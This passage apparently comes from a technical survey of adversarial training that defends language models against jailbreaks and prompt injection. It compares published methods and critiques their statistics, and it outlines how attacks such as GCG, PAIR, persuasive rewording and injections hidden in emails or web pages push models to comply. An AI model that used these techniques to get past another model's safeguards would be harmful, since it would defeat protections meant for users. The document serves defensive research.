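where x stands for the token vectors of the harmful request. The three terms are the toward loss, the away loss and the utility loss.

Finding one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with text attacks, including GCG, which appends tokens to a request, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. On the model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded for 10% of requests after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. A variant of their training without the vector attacks did not make another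 model more robust, so the attacks were essential to the method. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other trained models.

These certificates can't protect against text attacks by covering the attacked prompts. Two vectors of equal length that are 10% of that length apart have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Few tokens have another token this close, so most of the balls probably contain no other token. GCG and PAIR also change the number of tokens in the prompt, which puts the result outside the certified region. If training on these balls protects against text attacks, it must be because it also changes the model's behavior outside them, which can only be measured by attacking the model.

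One variant of the method blocked every attack on the small model Phi-3-mini, but the test used only 40 requests. Even if these were a random sample, the attacks' true success rate could be up to 7%, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the attacks tested. Like the gradient search of Dong and colleagues, the training provides no certificate even inside the balls. By contrast, training against IBP bounds produces networks that a verifier can often certify.

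Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG, and conclude that vector-attack loss can be a reliable proxy for GCG loss. The evidence for this is thin because the correlation apparently rests on four versions of one model. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of 0.99 gives for four data points.

They also report a failure in which their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and accept the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether or not the requests were harmful. The training requests were mostly commands, and a ball around a command doesn't contain a politely worded question.

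### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation of this transfer. They study a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the softmax. Its prompt contains N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model must predict y for a new x. Each yᵢ is a weighted sum of the numbers in xᵢ, with the same unknown weights in every example. A matrix W turns each x into an embedding Wx. In training, the attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In testing, the attacker may move the last M inputs by up to ρ before they are embedded.

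The case with one number per input shows how the training works. If W is the number σ, the inputs have variance 1 and there are many examples, the trained model predicts approximately

σ² / (σ² + ε²) × (the correct answer)

The prediction is correct when ε = 0 and half the correct value when ε = σ. Setting ε = σ also halves the effect of any change the attacker makes to the examples. Training against larger vector attacks makes the model respond less to its input, wherever the attack enters. In the extreme case, the model always predicts 0, so no attacker can change its prediction, but the model is useless.

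For the general case, Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack. When W stretches all directions equally, by a factor σ, and embeddings have d coordinates, the bound is proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × d / (1 + (ε/σ)⁴)

plus a constant. A larger ε reduces the first part but not the constant.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, the weights start from a special pattern, and the embedding has no more coordinates than the input. The training also minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss instead of the loss itself. Because σ describes the embedding after training, the bound would not improve if training made the vectors longer as ε grew. Miyato and colleagues prevented such lengthening by normalising the embeddings.

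A more basic limitation is that the attacker in the theory never chooses a token. Fu and Wang justify the comparison with language models by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. But any two different one-hot vectors are √2 (about 1.414) apart, whether the tokens are synonyms or opposites. A test radius ρ below √2 therefore allows no token swap, and a larger one allows a token to be swapped for any other. The theory shows that protection against small changes after a linear map also helps against small changes before it.

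Fu and Wang also tested continuous adversarial training on six real models, using 100 harmful requests. The first two result columns below show the success rates of the two attacks before and after training. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary prompts over an older model's, adjusted for length.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
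| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64% → 42% |

Protection carried over to text, and Mistral-7B became much harder to attack. It also became much worse at ordinary tasks, as one would expect if training makes a model respond less to its input.

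The theory also suggests that W should stretch all directions by similar amounts. When Fu and Wang added a penalty to encourage this, the preference score rose from 37% to 65% for Vicuna-7B, with slightly weaker protection, but fell from 46% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference, so these experiments give the theory only weak support.

### Adding reworded prompts

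Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, argue that vector training leaves models open to many text attacks because most changed vectors match no valid text. Their method first rewords the harmful request and then places the ball around the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the training region is

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

This is a separate ball around each rewording, so it can reach sentences that no small ball around the original contains. The results for Zephyr-7B were:

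| Training | GCG succeeds | Persuasive rewording succeeds | At least one of seven attacks succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Vectors alone | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings alone | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Balls around rewordings | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus GCG attacks | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

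The last column comes from XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals. Vector training protected well against appended tokens and poorly against rewording, while training on rewordings did the reverse. Combining the two worked much better than either alone. The success rates again come from 40 requests, so the difference between 15% and 7.5% is only three requests.

How well vector training appears to work depends on which attacks are tested and how their results are combined. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested what appears to be the same vector-trained Zephyr-7B and reported an average attack success rate of 5%. That average covers four attacks and excludes the automated rewordings that worked best in the *MixAT* tests. An attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works, so the 70% figure is closer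 to the actual risk.

A low success rate for the best of several attacks can still rise when someone invents another. Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests after training it with the *MixAT* method plus GCG attacks. Four attacks succeeded on 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the requests, so together they broke at most 10%. A fifth attack, which uses another language model to write varied and natural prompts, succeeded on 77%. A correct certificate holds against any new attack that stays inside the certified region.

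Hu and colleagues then trained on prompts of this natural kind and added vector changes. At least one attack succeeded on 36% of the requests, compared with 88% when either vector training or the varied prompts were used alone. This supports the conclusion of Dékány and colleagues that vector training is most useful when combined with varied text.

### When vectors did not help

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried vector training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the gender-term certificates.) Their baseline was Llama-3.1-8B trained on fixed text injections to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injected one. They then inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injection during training, in one of three positions,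 and searched for damaging values for five or ten steps. The results on 9,160 fixed test injections were:

| Position of the vectors | Search steps | Injections that succeed | Score on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors, text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random places | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random places | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
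| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning. None of the six versions was safer than the text-only baseline, and the two that came closest lost much of their ability. The gap between 1.8% and 2.2% is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from the vectors.

The experiments differ in several ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier successes. Xhonneux and colleagues compared vector training with no adversarial training. Chen, Peng and colleagues added vector training to training on text injections and compared the combination with text training alone, which had already reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 1.8%. Their experiment therefore measures only what the vectors add, and there was little room for improvement.

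The regions also differ. Xhonneux and colleagues put a small ball around every token of a request. Chen, Peng and colleagues added new vectors that started at the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They report no radius, so only the number and size of the search steps limited how far these vectors could move.

Refusing harmful requests is also easier to learn from distorted input than resisting prompt injections. The same short refusal is always correct for a harmful request, but a model facing a prompt injection must still understand and complete the user's task.

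Perhaps the most important difference is that Xhonneux and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the model, while Chen, Peng and colleagues report only a fixed test for the six versions. The 1.8% is the success rate of injections written in advance. Against attackers who adapted their text to the model, the same text-only baseline failed in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases. Vector training might have helped against those attackers, but Chen, Peng and colleagues don't report that test for the six versions.

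Chen, Peng and colleagues trained on text instead, partly because the attackers they have in mind submit text. For each training example, another language model made up to 240 attempts to write a successful injection. With this training and a new loss function, the success rates of three adaptive attacks fell to between 7.0% and 12.3%, with almost no loss of ability. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Vectors were originally used because text attacks took too much computation, but that is no longer true for a model of this size. The team also reports that the model resisted attacks delivered through images, although it had not been trained for that. These results are measurements and don't prove that the model is robust, and two of the three attacks stopped after at most 800 attempts per example.
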